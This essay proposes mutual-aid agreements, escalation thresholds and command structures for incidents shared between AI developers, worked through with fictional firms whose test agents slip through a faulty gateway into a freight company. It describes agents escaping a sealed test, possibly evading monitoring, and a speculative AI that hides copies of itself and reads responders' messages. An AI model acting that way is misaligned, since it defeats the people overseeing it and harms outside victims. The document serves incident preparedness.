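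Many of these records could end up in court. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders, in a process called discovery. If someone harmed by an AI agent sues the developer that ran it, their lawyers may ask a rival developer for messages written by its visiting analysts. A frank remark such as "they should have seen this in May" could become evidence. Engineers might therefore be cautious about what they write when colleagues most need their honest opinion.

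The 2015 Act gives less protection here than companies might expect. Under the U.S. Code, a company does not give up legal privilege, which keeps material such as a lawyer's advice out of evidence, by sharing threat information with the federal government. The clause does not mention information shared with another company, so a developer that shows its lawyers' analysis to a rival may lose the privilege. The Act also exempts material given to the government from public-records requests, but a litigant can still demand the developer's own copies.

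Federal officials may use the information to investigate certain crimes, including offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer's lawyers should know about this risk before the first incident, but it doesn't justify staying silent about an intrusion by the developer's own agents.

The companies should keep two sets of records. Their responders would share a factual log of times, systems and actions, written on the assumption that a court may read it. Each company's lawyers would keep a separate, private record of their advice and their views about fault. The companies could also sign an agreement stating that they have a common legal interest, which sometimes preserves privilege. A court might reject this if their real purpose was technical, so responders should not rely on it.

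The confidentiality clause must also allow members to make any report the law requires. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers reporting duties. Members can agree that a request for aid is not an official report, but any reporting duties set by law still apply.

### One request under two payment rules

Suppose an intruder enters the research systems of Alder, a fictional developer. Alder asks a competitor, Birch, for 12 log analysts to work five ten-hour days. Their 600 hours cost $90,000 at $150 an hour. Birch also supplies 100 AI chips around the clock for the five days. These 12,000 chip-hours cost $30,000 at an invented rate of $2.50 each.

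On the third day, Alder asks a Birch analyst to install a filter. The analyst makes an honest mistake, and the filter locks out one of Alder's customers, who claims $250,000 in lost sales. Under the proposed liability clause, Alder pays for damage that visitors cause while doing assigned work, unless they act recklessly or on purpose. The clause follows the states' compact, but the compact is law and can protect the assisting state from lawsuits. A contract between Alder and Birch does not bind the customer, who might still sue Birch, so Alder must promise to cover Birch's legal costs and any damages.

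| | Free aid | Reimbursed aid |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' time, $90,000 | Birch | Alder |
| Computing, $30,000 | Birch | Alder |
| Customer's claim, $250,000 | Alder | Alder |
| **Alder's total** | **$250,000** | **$370,000** |
| **Birch's total** | **$120,000** | **$0** |

If the analyst had acted recklessly, Birch would pay the customer's claim under either rule. Birch would also cover the medical bills if one of its analysts were hurt at work.

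A refund for Alder when the help it paid for goes wrong is probably not worth having, though Alder might argue for one, because Birch would have less reason to send anyone. If Birch had to contribute up to the amount of its fee, it would return the whole $120,000. That would leave Alder with a cost of $250,000 and Birch with a cost of $120,000, exactly as under free aid.

Free aid would suit short jobs, but favours may not even out, because developers differ greatly in size and nobody knows how often each will need help. Developers could make the first day free and charge for the rest. In this case, Birch would donate 120 hours of work and 2,400 chip-hours, worth $24,000 together, and Alder would pay the other $96,000. A rate of $150 an hour comes to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour working year, which might cover a security analyst but probably not a leading AI researcher.

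The victim should not have to pay for an incident that a developer caused. If the requesting party always paid, Hugging Face would have had to pay for help against OpenAI's agents. Working out who was responsible can take weeks, so the host could pay the assisting party from a common fund and recover the money later, as the government does after oil spills. If eight developers each deposited $250,000, the fund would hold $2 million, enough for 16 requests like Alder's.

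The host should also set the rates and receive the invoices. The exemption in the U.S. Senate bill would not cover exchanges of price or cost information, and Alder does not need to know what Birch pays for its staff or chips. Members should state that the rates apply only to mutual aid, so nobody mistakes them for an agreement on wages or what to charge customers for computing.

### Leaving and changing the agreement

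A member should be able to leave on 30 days' notice, as states can leave EMAC. Shorter notice would let a developer quit as soon as it expected an expensive request, and much longer notice might discourage companies from joining. A member that left would still have to pay its debts and preserve evidence. The duty of confidentiality could last ten years, as in the utilities' cyber programme, although members may want to protect trade secrets for as long as they stay secret.

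The other members could expel a company for misusing what it learned, after an independent person had examined the complaint. A two-thirds vote should be enough to change most clauses, because requiring everyone's consent would let a single competitor block every improvement. Changes that increase liabilities should bind only the members that accept them.

A company that leaves during an incident can recall its analysts, but it should give 12 hours' notice so that they can hand over their work.

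## Deciding who commands what

A mutual aid agreement can get Birch's analysts to Alder, but it doesn't settle who may switch off Alder's model, warn the public, or call a foreign government. Fire chiefs seldom face such questions during a fire, because the law and the fire's location usually determine who is in charge. AI developers have no equally clear rules, so they and the agencies they would work with should divide these powers in advance. They can do this in four steps: list the decisions, agree on when a joint response begins, choose a form of leadership, and write rules for deadlock and refusal.

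### Step one: list the decisions

Each organisation's role should match its actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications, its access to information, and its ability to respond. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sets out this principle in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

The same organisation won't always have the control, the information and the ability. In July 2026, only OpenAI could stop its agents, but Hugging Face had the log of what they had done on its systems. The principle also leaves out legal authority. A cloud provider's engineer may be able to copy a customer's files without having the right to. The table below therefore separates who can carry out a decision from who may lawfully make it. It describes the position in the United States in general terms, and lawyers would need to check each row against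 the members' contracts.

| Decision | Who can carry it out | Who has the legal right | Who should decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a model | The developer, or the cloud provider that runs it. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded | The developer, or the cloud provider if its contract allows. A court may order it, and the Commerce Department has forced it through export controls | The developer's duty officer |
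| Cut a customer off | The developer, or a company that resells its model | Either company, under its terms of service | The company that holds the account |
| Isolate a data centre | The operator | The operator, within its contracts. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect their own systems, but not private companies | The operator's duty manager |
| Warn the public | Any organisation that knows about the danger | Companies and agencies, within their duties of confidentiality | The organisation whose users are at risk, or CISA if several are affected |
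| Seize evidence | Investigators, usually with technical help from the owner | The FBI or police, with a warrant or the owner's consent | The FBI. Until it arrives, the owner preserves everything |
| Contact a foreign government | Any company or agency that has a contact there | A developer may notify a foreign victim or regulator, and sometimes must. The State Department speaks for the United States | The developer for a warning, the State Department for a request |

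Isolating a data centre needs the most preparation, because a hospital's records may sit in the same building as the misbehaving agents. The operator and the developer should work out beforehand which machines they can disconnect separately.

By contrast, many organisations can issue public warnings, so the warnings may conflict. Members could agree that anyone may tell its own users how to protect themselves, but that statements about the cause must wait for the leaders of the response. Otherwise, one company might blame an outside attacker while another blames a rival's agents.

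For every row, members should record a named person, a deputy, a phone number and a time limit. Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a person. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to write a policy that states the intended response to each defined scenario, and to build systems that enforce it automatically. If a gateway blocks an agent as soon as the agent tries to reach an unapproved website, the duty officer only has to decide whether to restore the agent's access.

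Few governments seem to have done this work. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that only five had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployed models, including suspending them or returning to an earlier version. About a quarter had such arrangements for setting the boundaries of responsibility. The assessment used public information, so it would have missed confidential plans.

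### Step two: agree when a joint response begins

There is no agreed threshold at which an AI incident becomes an emergency. In 2025, Somani and colleagues also found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. The federal guidance of October 2026 names some factors that affect severity, such as what the agents did and which systems they affected, but sets no common scale.

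An imperfect threshold for when AI developers call each other is probably better than none. Mengesha cites experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know how much is needed, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate. AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they can choose their threshold.

The most detailed proposal is for international incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria that officials would work through in order:

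1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No existing rule excludes it, as some do for military uses.
3. It involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer losing control. Any of these triggers escalation at once.
4. It shares a cause with other recent incidents. If so, officials assess them together.
5. It has caused a recognised type of harm that reaches one of the top two levels on a five-level scale.
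6. Containing it requires other countries.
7. It has caused permanent damage with effects in another country.
8. It was a near-miss that revealed a weakness others may share.

Officials then escalate the incident, discard it or issue an alert. If they escalate it, countries coordinate their response, while an alert leads to information sharing or technical support.

The third criterion is the most useful for developers to copy. A developer can't watch what a thief does with its weights, so by the time it has proof of harm, it could be too late to act. International health rules take the same approach by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, by contrast, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage.

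Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. But an incident of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent led only to an alert, and an alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no international action. A country might still need to respond to either one at home. The framework's designers ran this test themselves, on only ten cases, so the results are more useful for finding weak points than for showing that the criteria are reliable.

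Thresholds also have to be easy for a duty officer to check in the middle of the night. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, which an officer could hardly assess without a lawyer. European rules for banks are more practical because they use figures such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

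AI developers could start with two levels. The triggers and times here are invented, and members would need to adjust them after drills.

| Level | Any one of these is enough | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | An agent reaches the internet without permission. Someone reports suspicious activity by unknown agents. A serious jailbreak works on two developers' models | Duty officers speak within an hour and check their own records |
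| Joint response | Weights leave a developer's control. A developer can't confirm within 30 minutes that it has stopped its agents. Agents have entered an outside organisation's systems | The leaders named in advance start work within two hours |

Under these rules, what OpenAI's staff saw in late May 2026 would have caused an alert. Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 would have started a joint response before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

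Any member's duty officer, a victim or a government agency should be able to start either level without a vote. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

Easy activation will produce false alarms. If 20 people each spend four hours on one, at the $150 an hour used for Alder and Birch, it costs $12,000. One a month would cost $144,000 a year, which large developers can afford. The bigger risk is that people may stop taking the alarms seriously. Mengesha warns that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards. Members should review their triggers every few months, but keep the ones for stolen weights and uncontrolled agents even if those alarms rarely turn out to be real.

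### Step three: choose a form of leadership

Unified command, in which the responsible organisations jointly approve one plan, works best when a few organisations each control something essential. In the July intrusion, for example, OpenAI could stop the agents and Hugging Face could rebuild its machines, but neither could do both. The main objection is that nobody has final authority. In an oil spill, a federal coordinator can overrule the company, but American law provides no equivalent for AI, and companies that expect to sue each other have good reasons to disagree.

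A government lead would solve that problem. Ortega (2025) proposes a government-led system in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, written for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur break into a power company. If an amateur does so with the model's help in a realistic test, the developer would have an incident to report, even though no one lost power.

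The agency that receives the developer's 24-hour notice and coordinates containment could also investigate the model and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega models these powers on those of American regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and dangerous biological research. This is the strongest arrangement for an incident that needs warrants, intelligence or an order to several companies at once.

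However, the government can have legal power over a response and still lack the engineers to carry it out, as it learned when it depended on BP in 2010. Ortega's regime also covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use, which would close much of this gap.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, by contrast, deals with models that developers use internally, and its coordinating centre has no power of command. Evaluators and researchers would send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each one to a standing group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or stolen and sabotaged models. Each group would already have a plan for immediate steps, such as disconnecting a network or withdrawing access, and could take extreme cases to the National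 Security Council.

When several reports arrive together, the centre would rank them partly by "effective compute-at-risk", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by a score for its autonomy and a score for its reach, each between 0 and 1. Suppose two models took the same computing power to train, and one scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, which multiply to 0.08. The other scores 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.20, so the centre would deal with it first even though it is less autonomous. A weakness of this measure is that a model in a sealed test would score almost nothing, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in a sealed test. The proposal partly addresses this by setting a minimum reach score for very capable models.

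A coordinating centre is best for a jailbreak that works on several models, because quick warnings matter more than orders in that case, but nobody has to follow its advice. The proposal suggests that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receive the reports and that NIST's AI centre provide technical advice. It acknowledges that neither can currently require reports or enforce a response. BIS also administers export controls, so a developer may not be very candid with an office that could quickly restrict its model.

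If a response has to start within minutes, there may be no time for anyone to take charge. This is the strongest argument for filing plans in advance. In Mengesha's registry, an independent panel would choose the scenarios that the plans must cover, and the details could stay confidential among the organisations involved. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and a company that failed to act when the trigger in its own plan was met could forfeit a bond.

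The main objection is that companies value their freedom to decide later. Mengesha acknowledges that ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors, so they will resist precise promises. The bond would also have to be large. If suspending a model for three days would cost a developer $6 million in sales, the developer would save $5 million by breaking its promise and forfeiting a $1 million bond.

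Nobody appears to have tried any of the three AI proposals in a real incident. Members can use more than one form, and the kinds of shared incident differ enough to need different leaders. The following division of command would be a reasonable start, with filed plans covering the first minutes of every incident.

| Incident | Form of leadership | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's agents enter another organisation's systems | Unified command | The developer, the victim and a federal agency |
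| Several models share a weakness | Coordinating centre | The centre's duty officer, while each developer repairs its own model |
| An intruder compromises a common supplier | Coordinating centre | The centre compares the developers' findings, and the supplier runs its own clean-up |
| Someone steals model weights | Government lead | The FBI, with advice from the developer |
| One attacker uses several companies' models | Coordinating centre, then a government lead | The centre until the companies have matched their records, then the FBI |

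### Step four: settle deadlock and handovers

Suppose a developer wants to leave its agents running for an hour to learn how they communicate, while the victim wants them stopped. A simple rule would cover most such disagreements. If the commanders can't agree within 30 minutes, they take the option that is easiest to undo and review the decision within 12 hours. Here, the developer would pause the agents and save their memory so it could still study them later.

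The rule works less well if hospitals depend on the model. Switching it off is easy to reverse, but a patient may be harmed in the meantime. Members need someone to break the tie in these cases, which could be a duty director at the neutral host that keeps their contact list, chosen in advance and with no financial interest in any developer. The director's decision would bind the members by contract but not the FBI or CISA, so disputes with agencies would still have to go up to senior officials, as they do under PPD-41.

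Who is in command will often have to change as people learn more about an incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face would have been the sole commander at first, because it was the only known victim and nobody had identified the attacker. Once OpenAI recognised its own agents on July 20, the two companies could have formed a unified command. If investigators had instead traced the attack to a criminal group, the FBI might have taken the lead.

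For AI incidents, the usual ICS briefing for a new commander should also include a check on access. A new commander may have the authority to stop a model but lack the password, or may belong to a company that isn't allowed to see the logs. The handover should list the open decisions and the person who can carry out each one, and the old commander should stay on call for another shift.

### Whether the developer at fault may command

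The developer whose model caused the incident usually has to help run the response, but it also has the most to lose from an honest account. The oil-spill rules let the responsible party share command. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* is stricter. Its response groups would be independent of the developer that sent the report, and staff on loan from a developer would have to step aside when that developer was involved. Independence would matter most in the loss-of-control group.

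That rule could exclude the only people who understand the model if it were applied fully. A better compromise is to let the developer at fault share command over stopping its agents and repairing its systems, while other commanders decide how severe the incident is, who may see the evidence, what to tell victims and when the incident is over. The developer should also need their approval to restart the agents, so that it does not restart them too soon, as OpenAI did in early July 2026.

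During the first hours, responders may only suspect who is at fault, and a competitor could accuse a rival to push it out of key decisions. Restrictions on a suspected developer should therefore begin as soon as there is reasonable evidence, but lapse after 24 hours unless an outside evaluator confirms the developer's link to the incident.

### When a developer refuses

Other members can expel a developer that ignores an agreed decision, but expulsion won't stop its agents during the incident. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider might be able to stop them. The contract could let the provider shut down the affected machines when the developer hasn't responded within 30 minutes. This arrangement again applies the principle that roles should follow actual control, but it won't work if the developer owns its data centres.

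The government has said that it will enforce compliance itself. On October 9, 2026, leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that notifying officials and repairing the harm was "not optional", but they did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A few days later, Emil Michael, who is responsible for the Force's reporting process, named possible measures, including export controls and enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

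The government's use of export controls in June led Anthropic to shut down two of its models. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Within about a day, on June 12, the commerce secretary informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on June 30.

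Michael described the controls as a firm response to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a jailbroken model, and said they followed within two hours. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings.

Export controls were fast, but they are a poor fit for most shared incidents. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", in the wording Froman quotes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. During an incident, an order like this could remove some of the engineers who know the model best. It also wouldn't have stopped American staff at OpenAI from running the tests that went wrong in July.

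The legal basis is uncertain too. When someone abroad uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, so lawyers dispute whether this is an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. A developer with good lawyers might therefore contest the next order.

A company may also be slower to report if it expects hostility from the official who designs the reporting process. Rasser notes that Michael had earlier called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" on social media, though Rasser's argument does not depend on the June order being retaliation.

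Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review security concerns about any developer's model and have emergency powers in proportion to the danger. Such an agency might first order a company to preserve its logs, then to disable one feature, and only then to suspend the model. Critics could object that industry or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser reasonably answers that the present system is already vulnerable to capture, because one company's untested claims led the government to shut down another's models. No such agency appears to exist yet, so for now developers should write their own graded steps into the agreement, so that the government can ask for something less drastic than a shutdown.

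### Developers in other countries

American export controls do little to constrain a Chinese developer that runs its own model on servers in China. If the model's weights are public, even the Chinese government can't withdraw every copy. Working with the developer therefore depends mostly on its willingness to help and on its own government's system.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents, including attacks carried out with AI and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic monitoring of model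 inputs and outputs.

Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test their models and fix weaknesses promptly. The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote concern each company's own models, so they would not clearly oblige a company to warn a foreign competitor.

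Severity levels also cause confusion. China's guidelines have four, the draft American plan for cyberattacks has six, and Gomez and colleagues use five. If a Chinese official reports a level-two incident, an American duty officer may not know whether to wake anyone. Cross-border messages should state facts instead of levels, such as which systems the agents entered and whether they are still running.

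The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets firmer deadlines. Companies report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a similar clause would be useful in any agreement between companies in different countries.

American and Chinese developers are unlikely to lend each other staff or logs soon, but a much smaller arrangement might be possible, with a named contact on each side, a short form for warnings and a test call every few months. Companies could do this directly where the law allows, or through their governments' cyber emergency teams. A World Internet Conference report recommends specialist contact points of this kind. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, but no American frontier developer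 did. Of the 24 countries assessed in the report, only seven had relatively stable arrangements for notifying other countries about risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

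## Running and rehearsing a joint response

An agreement and a division of powers only help if tired people can apply them in the middle of the night. The example below tests the response times and thresholds proposed so far against an invented three-day incident involving fictional companies.

### One incident from first alert to 72 hours

Alder, Birch and Cedar are rival AI developers that test their agents behind a gateway from Hazel, a software supplier. The gateway should let agents reach only approved outside systems, but Hazel's latest update has a flaw. On Monday evening, Alder's agents are practising break-ins on a dummy network when some of them get through the gateway and enter the systems of Rowan, a freight company. Nobody told them to do this, so it is a control incident. It is also a shared incident, because Birch and Cedar use the same gateway.

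Such a failure is easy to imagine. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design their security assuming that agents will often find and exploit flaws.

Alder's monitoring raises the alarm at 1 a.m. on Tuesday. The table shows the main decision at each stage.

| Time since alarm | Decision, and who takes it | Aid requested | Entry in the action plan | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | Cut the agents off. An automatic rule acts, and Alder's duty officer confirms | None | Keep every agent in this test offline (spoken) | Traffic continues after the cut-off |
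| 10 minutes to 2 hours | Start a joint response. Alder's duty officer | Birch and Cedar check their own tests | By 5:30 a.m., each developer reports whether its agents got through (spoken) | Someone wants proof of harm before calling Rowan |
| 2 to 12 hours | Disconnect Rowan's booking system. Rowan | Twelve log analysts from Birch | By 1 p.m., list every Rowan account the agents used | Alder's list of affected machines differs from Rowan's |
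| 12 to 24 hours | Warn the public about the gateway. CISA | Secure machines from the neutral host | By midnight, confirm that Hazel has reached every customer | The people who answered the first call are still working |
| 24 to 48 hours | Reconnect Rowan. Rowan's management | A model-behaviour specialist from an outside evaluator | Replace all passwords on the list before reconnecting | The deadline moves forward without new evidence |
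| 48 to 72 hours | Restart a few of Alder's agents. The other commanders must approve | None, and Birch's analysts hand over their work | Run ten agents under close watch for 12 hours | Nobody is responsible for the remaining repairs |

The automatic rule works within a minute, but according to the logs, the agents have been in contact with Rowan since 7 p.m. They have had six hours to copy passwords or leave a program running. Access by agents to an outside organisation's systems meets the threshold for a joint response, so Alder's duty officer starts one before anyone knows what the agents did there.

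The officer then phones Rowan, but the night dispatcher thinks the call is a scam and hangs up. Rowan calls back only after CISA confirms the story. Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so a freight company has probably never read it. Members should keep a short script for calling a victim, with a government number the victim can look up independently.

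By 3:30 a.m., Alder, Rowan and CISA have formed a unified command. Rowan wants to wipe its machines and rebuild them before the morning deliveries, while CISA wants copies for the investigators. Wiping can't be undone, so they agree to copy the machines first, and Rowan sends out the first trucks with paper schedules.

Meanwhile, the coordinating centre collects the developers' answers. Cedar's agents also got through the gateway but reached only a public weather site. Birch's agents did not get through, and Birch had not installed the update. These answers suggest that the update is the cause. Alder could not have worked this out so quickly from its own records. Hazel tells its customers to go back to the previous version.

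On Tuesday afternoon, the analysts start reviewing what the agents did. NSA's examples of harm would serve as a first checklist: agents may contact systems they have no permission to use, move sensitive data, or exploit flaws to gain access. The analysts also have to find out whether the agents deliberately evaded monitoring or the monitor missed them.

Alder has an interest in a reassuring answer, so people from Birch and an outside evaluator should check its analysis. Their report to the commanders should separate what they saw from what they infer, rank the possible explanations, and include any disagreement and missing evidence. A confident summary without these could lead the commanders to reconnect Rowan too early.

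Suppose the analysts see a 10 percent chance that the agents left a way back into Rowan's network. Waiting another day would let them rule this out but cost Rowan $300,000. A second intrusion would cost $5 million, so the expected loss from reconnecting now is $500,000, and waiting looks cheaper. But this calculation leaves out a hospital that is waiting for a delivery of medicine. The analysts can estimate the chance of another intrusion, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh it against a patient's treatment. Rowan's management should make that decision, with public officials involved if the danger extends beyond Rowan and its customers. The command should record who decided, when and on what evidence.

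By Thursday, customers and journalists have noticed that something is wrong. The command can tell them which services it has paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, without explaining how to get through the gateway. Alder restarts ten agents with its partners' approval. The joint response ends early on Friday, though the FBI's investigation and Hazel's repairs will take longer.

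### Staffing for 60 responders

By 1 p.m. on Tuesday, the response has 60 people doing hands-on work. At five people per supervisor, they need 12 team leaders. Twelve leaders are too many for one person to direct, so they need three branch directors, who report to one operations chief. The response then has 76 people, including 16 supervisors.

| Branch | Responders | Team leaders | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
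| Containment | 20 | 4 | Keep the agents offline and close their routes into Rowan |
| Evidence | 25 | 5 | Copy and read the logs |
| Repair | 15 | 3 | Fix the gateway and rebuild Rowan's machines |

Birch's 12 analysts fit this structure. Two of them each lead a team of five others, so the visitors still work under leaders from Birch, and both leaders report to the evidence branch's director.

The response needs 152 people to work around the clock in 12-hour shifts, not counting the commanders and the planning and logistics staff. Few developers could spare that many for three days. The night shift could be smaller, since some work, such as rebuilding Rowan's machines, can wait until morning.

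If each supervisor oversaw seven people, the response would need nine team leaders, two branch directors and a chief, four fewer supervisors than with five people each. This might work for engineers who know one another, but five is safer for people from several companies who work remotely and have never met.

A first-night response of eight people doesn't need three branches. The operations chief can add teams as more people arrive, but should leave the few researchers who understand Alder's agents free to study those agents.

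### When agents act faster than people can plan

In a disaster, one action plan often covers 12 or 24 hours, but an AI agent can try thousands of passwords in the time it takes the commanders to join a call.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has already called for faster containment of intrusions that use AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). *How to Slow Down Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (gHale, 2026) reports on a federal advisory about attackers who use such agents to automate stages of an intrusion. By November 2026, CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The agents in these incidents, unlike Alder's, follow an attacker's instructions, but defenders have just as little time to stop them.

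Shorter operational periods would help a little, but they would take up much more of the supervisors' time. If each new plan takes 45 minutes of every supervisor's time, the 16 supervisors on duty spend 24 of their 384 working hours a day on planning with two 12-hour periods. With two-hour periods they spend 144 hours, more than a third of the total, and the teams have to keep changing direction. It makes more sense to start with short spoken plans and lengthen the periods as the incident slows down, as Alder and its partners do.

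Even a ten-minute plan would be too slow to stop an agent that is copying passwords, so members have to authorise some actions in advance. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) describes a 90-day FBI campaign that urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that might interrupt critical services. Rowan's night manager, for example, should be able to disconnect the booking system without calling an executive.

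For the fastest incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, automatic controls that disconnect a system when it passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors have similar systems for emergency shutdown. Circuit-breakers are meant to be quick to reset, and if one fails, the system should stay disconnected.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to oversee them. An AI system that deliberately resists control would require a series of increasingly severe measures, which people authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the danger is over. Responders may not know which kind of incident they have. At 1 a.m., Alder's officer cannot tell whether the agents got through a faulty gateway by accident or made a deliberate effort to escape.

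Responders could reasonably use the breaker in both cases but reset it as cautiously as if the agents were hostile. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat would put responders back where they started. The proposal also suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, which is roughly what Alder does with its ten agents.

This framework concerns catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Alder's incident is much smaller, and a breaker that disconnects one test would be enough. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm could do enormous harm.

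### The cost of false alarms

False alarms also matter at a smaller scale. Suppose Alder runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, or ten a day. If each false alarm pauses a single task for 15 minutes and costs $200, Alder loses $730,000 a year. If each one instead took a public model offline for 15 minutes, and the model earned $2 million a day, Alder would lose about $76 million a year.

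Alder could require two monitors to agree before it disconnects a whole model. If their mistakes were independent, false alarms would fall from ten a day to one every hundred days, but two monitors that each catch 90 percent of real incidents would agree on only 81 percent of them. In practice, two monitors that look for similar things would probably make some of the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less.

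The best compromise is to let any single alarm pause one task, but to require stronger evidence or a person's approval for any action that affects customers. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that people who don't know how far an incident has spread may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. Good records of what each agent can reach would let them switch off less of it.

Companies that depend on AI can limit the damage by making their systems easier to separate. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) reports on advice to build isolation points into the computer systems that control physical equipment, so that essential services can continue while part of the system is offline. Rowan could keep its trucks running on Tuesday because it could disconnect its booking system from everything else.

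### Restricting a model that customers already use

Suppose Alder also sells an agent product that uses Hazel's gateway. Alder has to protect outsiders from the flaw without cutting off customers unnecessarily. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt to plan for problems that appear after a model's release, sorts the measures available to a developer into five groups. The last column applies them to Alder's product.

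| Measure | What the developer can do | Use in Alder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved customers | Keep emergency services connected |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests or actions | Slow the agents while staff read the logs |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs or limit how independently an agent acts | Require a person's approval for each outside action |
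| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications or remove tools such as web browsing | Turn off all tools that use the gateway |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model or cut its power | Stop the product if the other measures fail |

Alder would probably begin by turning off web access. Most customers could still use the product to write or analyse documents, and the flaw would no longer matter to them. Engineers can combine measures, for example by restoring web access only for approved customers who need it urgently.

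However, an approved list would not be enough if Alder's agents might have stolen customers' passwords. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

Shutting down a model gets harder as more people depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other businesses had built anything on them. A widely used model, by contrast, might help run a hospital or an energy company. Developers and such customers should agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write it into their contracts. Staff also need to practise the fallback, because people who have relied on an AI system for a year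 may have forgotten how to do the work without it.

O'Brien and colleagues also describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production. Members could give every responder a similar power to pause the agents in an incident. Restarting them would still need the commanders' approval, so one person's mistake could delay work but could not put the agents back online.

None of these measures works on stolen weights or on a model that people can download.

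### When an AI system may be reading the messages

Agents that have broken into a developer's network may be able to read its email. They might learn which accounts responders plan to close, or send a message that appears to come from the operations chief. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides copies of itself, leaves a program to watch the news and private communications, and restarts once people relax their controls. That scenario is speculative, but a human attacker who could read the responders' messages would also be dangerous.

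Members should set up a separate communication channel before any incident, on devices and accounts that their AI agents have never been able to access. The channel needs its own passwords, since agents with a stolen company login could otherwise use it to get in. A paper list of phone numbers is also useful. AI can imitate a familiar voice, so anyone who receives an unexpected order by phone should hang up and call back on the listed number. Responders should also keep AI note-takers and assistants out of their calls unless they have checked where the recordings go.

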